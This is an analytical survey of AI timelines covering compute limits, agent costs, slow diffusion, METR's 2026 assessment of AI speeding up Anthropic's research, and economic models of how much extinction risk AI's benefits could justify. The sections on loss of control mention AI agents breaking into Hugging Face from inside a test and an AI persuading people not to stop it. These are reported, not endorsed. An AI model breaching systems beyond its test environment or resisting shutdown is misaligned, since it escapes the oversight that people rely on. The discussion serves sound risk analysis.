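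Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit and chip production next. These limits may not stop progress this decade, but a slowdown afterwards could matter a great deal. Suppose computation now quadruples every year, and each quadrupling improves AI by the same amount. If growth in computation then fell to 40% a year, each such improvement would take about four years, and progress that now takes three years would take about twelve. Better algorithms would still help, but possibly less than before, since researchers need computing power to test them.

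Data could also run short. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good text, and that models could use it up between 2026 and 2032. LeCun says a typical model trains on about 30 trillion, which leaves room for a tenfold increase. By the usual rule that data should grow as the square root of computation, this would be enough for training runs that use a hundred times as much computation.

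Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but Ord objects that it suits mathematics and code better than most other work. He says an AI that learned to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. His argument would be much weaker if training on mathematics and code also made models better at running cafés.

Ord also suspects that part of METR's trend comes from spending more on each task. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace:

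| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its most economical length | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near the limit of its ability | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

If each new record costs more per hour, AI could become able to do a job long before it is cheap enough for employers to use. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

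Later analyses suggest that the high cost of running AI agents would cause only a short delay. Redwood Research found that the cost of AI relative to people had not risen across successive leading models. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was limited to 1/32 of what a person would cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, it would take 12 to 17 months for an agent costing ten times as much as a person to reach the same cost.

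The forum post *Agent economics* argues that lower prices won't help much unless agents also become more reliable. In a simple version of its model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work and starts again whenever it fails. If it completes tasks of length h half the time, it needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average to complete a task of length t. If the agent costs c per hour of work and a person costs w, the agent is cheaper only when t is less than h × log₂(w/c). An agent at 1/32 of the human price is therefore cheaper than a person for tasks up to five times h. Halving its price raises that limit only to six times h, but doubling h doubles the limit.

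The post concludes that AI won't be able to do long tasks without a breakthrough in continual learning, which some people expect to take 5 to 20 years. But METR has measured the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, doubling every few months without any such breakthrough.

In February 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and only a little in 2026. He thought companies could still increase the computation they use for reinforcement learning about a hundredfold. If AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace through 2028, he will have been wrong about the slowdown, but METR's current tasks are too short to show whether that happens.

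### From a working system to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies although both transformed society. They divide the process into stages, which Jotwell illustrates with the example of lawyers:

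1. **Invention.** A company develops a better language model.
2. **Application.** Somebody turns it into a legal research tool. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, warns that testing a model doesn't tell anyone whether the product will be useful.
3. **Adoption.** Law firms buy the tool, train their staff and work out when to trust it.
4. **Institutional change.** Firms reorganise and charge for different things, while courts and regulators write new rules.

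Courts don't rewrite their rules any faster when AI models improve. Factories were also slow to adapt to electric motors. They gained little when they first replaced their steam engines, and the large gains came after owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also helps keep AI under control. In their view, an AI system has power only if people give it access to things that matter, and people will probably grant that access gradually, as the system proves itself in less important work. Accidents would then happen on a small scale, giving companies and regulators time to respond. They would rely on familiar safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access, even if nobody could be sure that a system's goals were right. Aalborg University summarises their view as the claim that existing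 institutions are enough to maintain human control.

Radiology fits their account of jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs far more radiologists than it did in 2016. But those models do only parts of a radiologist's job, so the example can't show what a hospital would do with AI that could do the whole job.

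Critics can reply that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. According to *From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, France's data protection regulator, people took up generative AI faster than smartphones, and it became part of daily life for a third of users in France in less than three years. LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using neural networks within 18 months of the first papers showing that they helped. That change was easy because engineers replaced one hidden component with another and users had nothing to learn.

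Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people can get access to AI instantly but still need time to integrate it into their work. The evidence so far supports them, since workers were using AI for only about 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. Acemoglu's low estimate of productivity gains also assumed limited adoption. Their theory would be in doubt if large firms handed whole departments over to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to run them. Alexander thinks this could happen if AI managed its own adoption.

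### Why Alexander's two medians don't add up

Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and his median for the diffusion gap, the further wait until AI does half of knowledge work, is ten years. On these forecasts, AI has a less than even chance of doing half of knowledge work by 2044, the sum of the two medians, because a long delay at either stage can push the date past 2044, and a short delay at the other often won't make up for it.

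The table shows this with four equally likely dates for AGI and four equally likely gaps, all invented to fit Alexander's probabilities. Each cell gives the year when AI does half of knowledge work.

| AGI arrives | 2-year gap | 6-year gap | 15-year gap | 40-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 | 2067 |
| 2031 | 2033 | 2037 | 2046 | 2071 |
| 2039 | 2041 | 2045 | 2054 | 2079 |
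| 2060 | 2062 | 2066 | 2075 | 2100 |

If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, all sixteen results are equally likely. Only six of them fall by 2044, a 38% chance, and the median lies between 2046 and 2054.

Adding the medians would work if an earlier AGI always came with a shorter gap. The possible results would then be 2029, 2037, 2054 and 2100, and 2044 would fall between the middle two. Recursive self-improvement could produce this pattern by bringing AGI sooner and making it better at managing its own adoption. But a late AGI might also spread quickly, since firms would have had years to get used to earlier AI systems.

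### Delays that protect jobs but not control

The reasons for delay would not all protect people in the same way:

| Reason | Would it delay AGI itself? | Would it delay job losses? | Would it delay loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the physical world | Yes, if AGI must plan as well as people do | Yes, especially in physical jobs | Partly, because AI could still do harm through computers |
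| Unreliability | Yes, under most definitions | Yes | Less, because an attacker can fail many times |
| No learning on the job | Yes, under most definitions | Yes | Partly |
| Shortage of chips, power or data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High running costs | No | Yes | Little, because a developer can afford a few expensive systems |
| Slow adoption and regulation | No | Yes | Only if AI needs wide adoption to take over |

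An employer needs an accountant to get the figures right nearly every time, but an agent breaking into a network can fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. Cost also limits some uses more than others. An AI that costs $50,000 per task would be too expensive for most businesses, but its developer might pay that for an important piece of AI research.

Slow adoption offers little protection against losing control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, which didn't depend on customers adopting them. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed test environments, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If he is right, people's safety depended on how well one company had built its test environment, and slow adoption elsewhere didn't help. Recursive self-improvement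 could likewise begin once a few AI companies use their own systems for research, even if law firms and hospitals adopt AI slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI able to break into a company would still need much wider access to run a country. Alexander partly agrees. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a far more powerful superintelligence with less need to spread. But he thinks AI could reach that point sooner if it became extremely good at persuading people not to stop it. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

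Slow adoption could make it harder to prevent a loss of control. Ord suggests that mass unemployment might lead voters to support slowing AI down. If AI gains dangerous abilities while most people still have their jobs, that support may come too late.

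## November 2026: evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and the forecasts it changed

The shortest forecasts depend on whether AI companies can use their own systems to speed up the research that produces better systems. On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic, and five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier.

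### How the loop could grow or fade

Recursive self-improvement could begin as a gradual speed-up, long before machines do all the research:

1. Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so they get more research done each month.
2. The extra research produces a better model sooner.
3. The better model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. Meanwhile the easiest improvements run out, so each further advance takes more research than the last.

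As in Good's argument, AI research keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Suppose AI already lets a company make in six months the progress that once took a year, and each further year's worth of progress makes AI 50% more useful to researchers. The table shows how many months each of the next four years' worth of progress would take, with invented figures for the growing difficulty.

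| Extra research needed for each step | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more than the last | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 18 |
| 50% more | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 80% more | 6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 32 |

At the old pace the four steps would take 48 months. In the top row any number of steps would fit into 30 months, which would be an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row AI helps a lot at first, but the benefit wears off.

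Waiting for experiments and training runs also limits the speed-up, because a more capable AI assistant doesn't make the chips run faster. The last few human tasks limit economic growth in the same way. AI could reduce the waiting if it developed what researchers call taste, the ability to pick the experiments worth running, because researchers would then need to run fewer experiments.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Showing that the loop has started therefore requires working out how much of the extra speed comes from AI, as well as measuring a faster pace.

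In July, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself, according to METR's list of notes. METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

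METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

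The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI devised. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that a statistical model puts AI models and tests on one scale, so analysts can score a model from whichever tests it has taken. They then fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and compare the slopes. If models gained 15 points a year before that date and 28.5 points a year after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

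METR put the break at October 2025. The table gives its results along with an earlier one of Anthropic's own.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main result | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, in its document on the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
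| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR's result is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including these models affects the shape of the trend, because a sceptic looking only at public models could say there had been one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

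The figure of 1.4 is the best reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can adopt methods others have already found, so its progress looks fast until it catches up. But Anthropic's models were among the strongest in the world throughout 2026, so this explains the past few months less well than late 2025.

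### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

Even with training computation ruled out, the acceleration could have come from other inputs, such as more staff and more computing power for experiments. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much came from AI. METR calls its own 80% figure substantially uncertain, and it is probably the least certain number in the report.

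In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

AI was mostly assisting people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

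METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. The true acceleration could be higher if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates AI's practical effects. It could be lower if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if gains on tasks that software can grade automatically don't carry over to other work.

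### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish also said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

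The reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help any competitor. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgment, as METR itself says. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

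Anthropic's motives are hard to judge. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors, but that evidence was also awkward because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

METR has criticised Anthropic's own risk reports, which gives some reason to think it was not simply being polite to its host. In May, METR (2026) said that a report Anthropic published in February had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR reviewed the next report in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the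 August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### From METR's estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast. METR's estimates of 1.9 and 80% are both uncertain, and changing either would change the result.

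| Total acceleration | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times (main result) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress rose with the square root of the research work people do, for example, they would have to become 2.9 times as productive.

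The estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's boldest, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The project had also judged then that AI was progressing more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of that scenario.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

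| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
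| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The project's full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop and usually assumes better initial research taste. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that match only the November figure.

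These dates are not fully independent, because most of the methods start from Anthropic's figures or from METR's account of them. If the company's index exaggerates recent progress, several of the dates will be too early.

Keeping only the simulations that match a surprising result also assumes that the result is right, but when a measurement contradicts a model, either may be wrong. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR would publish findings like these 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it weren't. The findings would then raise the chance of such a speed-up from 4% to 20%, so it would still be unlikely. The project had good reasons to trust its model less than this example assumes, since it had listed serious weaknesses in it three months before. But Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been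 wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

They now forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland seems to have changed his forecast the most. In August he gave a 50% chance that the automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by January 2030. He and his colleagues now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for building it.

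Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shares their alarm but disagrees that METR's report was a reason for it. He changed his forecast only slightly. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was getting faster. He was surprised, however, that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He thinks anyone who moved their dates a lot in November was probably right to, but had made a mistake earlier.

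### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The strongest evidence against SAR in 2027 comes from other AI companies' records of their own work. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks that staff gave to AI agents. He finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR-style time horizons give figures 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, and the figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

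Part of the gap was predictable, because METR timed people new to the software, who had taken up to 18 times longer than its maintainers in the earlier experiment. That could account for most of a 33-fold difference, but probably not all. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* show that the choice of 80% also matters. The paper estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own, and fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those estimates gives rough time horizons.

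| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam is right about reliability and that the forecasters are right that agents are quickly getting better at longer tasks. An agent that often completes three-hour tasks but sometimes fails at 15-minute ones is useful to a researcher who checks its work, but it could not replace the researcher.

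The records may understate progress. People probably give agents harder and vaguer jobs as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate.

Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents remain weak at planning experiments and at research judgment, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

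OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents does as much as ten people without them, so the agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. If progress rises with the square root of research work, as in the earlier example, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical and put to one company's staff, but it's a useful check on Anthropic's 12-fold figure because people had to weigh the agents against losing colleagues.

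Naam's evidence doesn't refute METR's estimate, because METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and assistance can double a company's pace even if the agents aren't reliable enough to work alone. His evidence counts more heavily against the AI Futures Project's further claim that this assistance will turn into full automation within about a year.

### Harder tests of judgment

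METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave some support to both sides. It updated the time-horizon chart on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

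That same month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Software can check every line of such a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, but nothing can check so quickly whether a new test of AI is worth running. Much of AI research is code with a measurable result, so it falls between these two cases, and the dispute over 2027 is largely about which one it resembles more.

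The pace shown on METR's chart seems sound as far as it has been tested. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

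### What to watch in 2027

If the implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will be about 15 hours at the end of 2027. AI would then succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, which is nowhere near enough to replace a research team. For SAR to arrive in 2027, progress on real tasks would have to speed up sharply, and the speedup should show in measurements that companies and METR already make.

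| Measurement | Late 2026 | If SAR is close | If real work keeps lagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace on the capability index, all developers | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | Above 80% by autumn, including research planning | Rises slowly and unevenly |
| 80% time horizon on real research tasks | 9 to 16 minutes | Many hours | An hour or less |
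| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None | A steady supply | Few or none |
| Highly significant autonomous contributions to model training | None yet | Routine | Rare |

The capability index is the weakest of these, because companies train for benchmarks and the best models already get nearly everything right on many of them. OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word. It published how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and called on other companies to do the same. Comparing the perplexity of models trained with equal computation would show how fast the methods are improving, though it would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

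None of this would show how much of the progress comes from AI. A company could test that most cleanly by randomly assigning some research teams to work without agents for a few months, then comparing their results with those of the other teams. However, the answers OpenAI's researchers gave suggest that few teams would volunteer for such an experiment.

The results would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's three newest ones raised METR's estimate while the public was still judging the company by older models, so a trend based only on released models might not show a sharp acceleration until months after it began.

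## Weighing abundance against catastrophe

People who agree that AGI is near can still disagree about whether to hurry to build it, because they differ on whether developers can align very capable systems, whether companies and governments would catch mistakes in time, and how much risk the benefits justify. Experiments and incidents can help answer the first two questions. The third is about values, so two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may answer it differently.

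President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He denies the risk rather than accepting it for the sake of the benefits. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", as reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but he is still building AI. He needs either an answer to the third question or a reason to think that somebody less careful would take the risk anyway.

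### How much risk could tenfold wealth justify?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out when a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone. A simplified one-off gamble shows the main idea. Suppose AI will either multiply everybody's consumption by ten or kill everyone:

1. Give death a value of 0 and an average American life today a value of 6. On this scale, a 1% rise in today's consumption is worth 0.01.
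2. Work out V, the value of a life with ten times the consumption.
3. Take the gamble if the chance of survival multiplied by V is more than 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/V.

V depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a life is 6 + ln c, so at c = 10, V is 8.3 and the acceptable risk is 28%. At a risk aversion of 2, the value is 7 − 1/c, so at the same c, V is 6.9 and the acceptable risk is 13%. However large c gets, this second figure never exceeds about 14%, because the value of a life can't rise above 7.

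| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk for tenfold consumption | For a hundredfold | For unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 28% | 43% | Anything short of certain death |
| 1.5 | 19% | 23% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The 5% risk that Carlsmith originally estimated would be acceptable in every row. Christiano's even odds at full speed would be acceptable only if utility were logarithmic and consumption rose more than 400-fold. Values matter most for estimates in between, such as Amodei's one in four. If "really badly" meant that everyone died, a tenfold rise in consumption would justify that risk only in the top row.

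The value of 6 matches Jones's calibration. He starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Economists infer such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and people might demand far more to accept a risk that would also kill their children and everyone else. The formula for a risk aversion of 2 also fails at low incomes, because it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and more than half the world's people live on less than that.

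Jones's own limits are lower than those in the table. At a risk aversion of 2, he accepts a risk of 4.9% for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and 7.1% for AI that brings unlimited wealth at once. The second figure is half the limit in the one-off gamble. In his model the economy keeps growing by 2% a year without AI, so people who turn down AI still get richer.

Jones also asked how long people should run an AI if each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the growth is worth more than that. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once the risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption. With logarithmic utility, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With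 a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they have faced a 4% chance. But if the annual risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the method. Since doubling the risk can reverse the answer, the calculation can't settle much while expert estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

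### If AI also lengthens lives

Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Suppose AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 to 200 years. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, and at 3 it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. For people this risk-averse, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

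Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. But Jones finds that a risk of about 90% can be acceptable if AI does lengthen lives, because every later generation would live longer too.

The 90% figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Without AI, the death rate in Jones's model stays at 1% forever. If people could build a safer AI fifty years later, or find the same medicine without it, most future generations would lose nothing from the delay. Bostrom (2003) compared sooner with later and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

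### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

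The same arithmetic would justify a treatment that gave 3% of people another 1,400 years and killed everyone else, which most people would find monstrous. Jones's model similarly equates the certain death of a tenth of the population with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He accepts that many people would regard extinction as worse. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says a full answer would have to include other important factors.

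The answer is more moderate if the alternative to building superintelligence now is building it later rather than never. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could immediately prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only lives, if it reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

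Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AGI starts at 20% and safety research halves it every five years. If 0.76% of people die each year, delaying AGI by about ten years would give the average person the best chance of living to benefit, and by then the risk would be about 5%. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, the best delay would be about two years. A constant 2.5% rate would leave people 40 years to live on average, but most deaths come in old age, so 0.76% is a better guide to a short delay.

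In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety improves very quickly, because a little waiting is enough, or if safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A late pause would let researchers study the dangerous system itself, but it would require a developer to stop when carrying on looked most profitable and to keep the system secure in the meantime.

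The results can also be sensitive to coding errors. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, which adds pauses and safety research to Jones's model, carries a correction from August 2025. After fixing an error in his code, Houlden found cases in which the best choice was to pause.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, compares two options with invented numbers. AGI could arrive in 3 years with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or a pause could delay it to 15 years from now and reduce that chance to 5%. With rough American death rates, the chance of being alive after AGI arrives would be:

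| Age now | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 92% |
| 75 | 72% | 31% |

Someone aged 30 who cares only about their own survival should prefer the pause. The choice is harder for someone aged 75, because Mironov gives AI only a 20% chance of curing all illness if it kills no one. They would have a 14% chance of a cure without the pause and a 6% chance with it, but forgoing the pause would increase their risk of losing the ordinary years they have left.

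Many people also care about others. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but people also care about their parents. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent under present circumstances.

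Mironov points out that the people who decide whether to build AGI face the same chance of death as the public, but could gain enormous power if it obeys them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce total risk, because selfish developers should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. If a new technique made a launch just safe enough for them, they might go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

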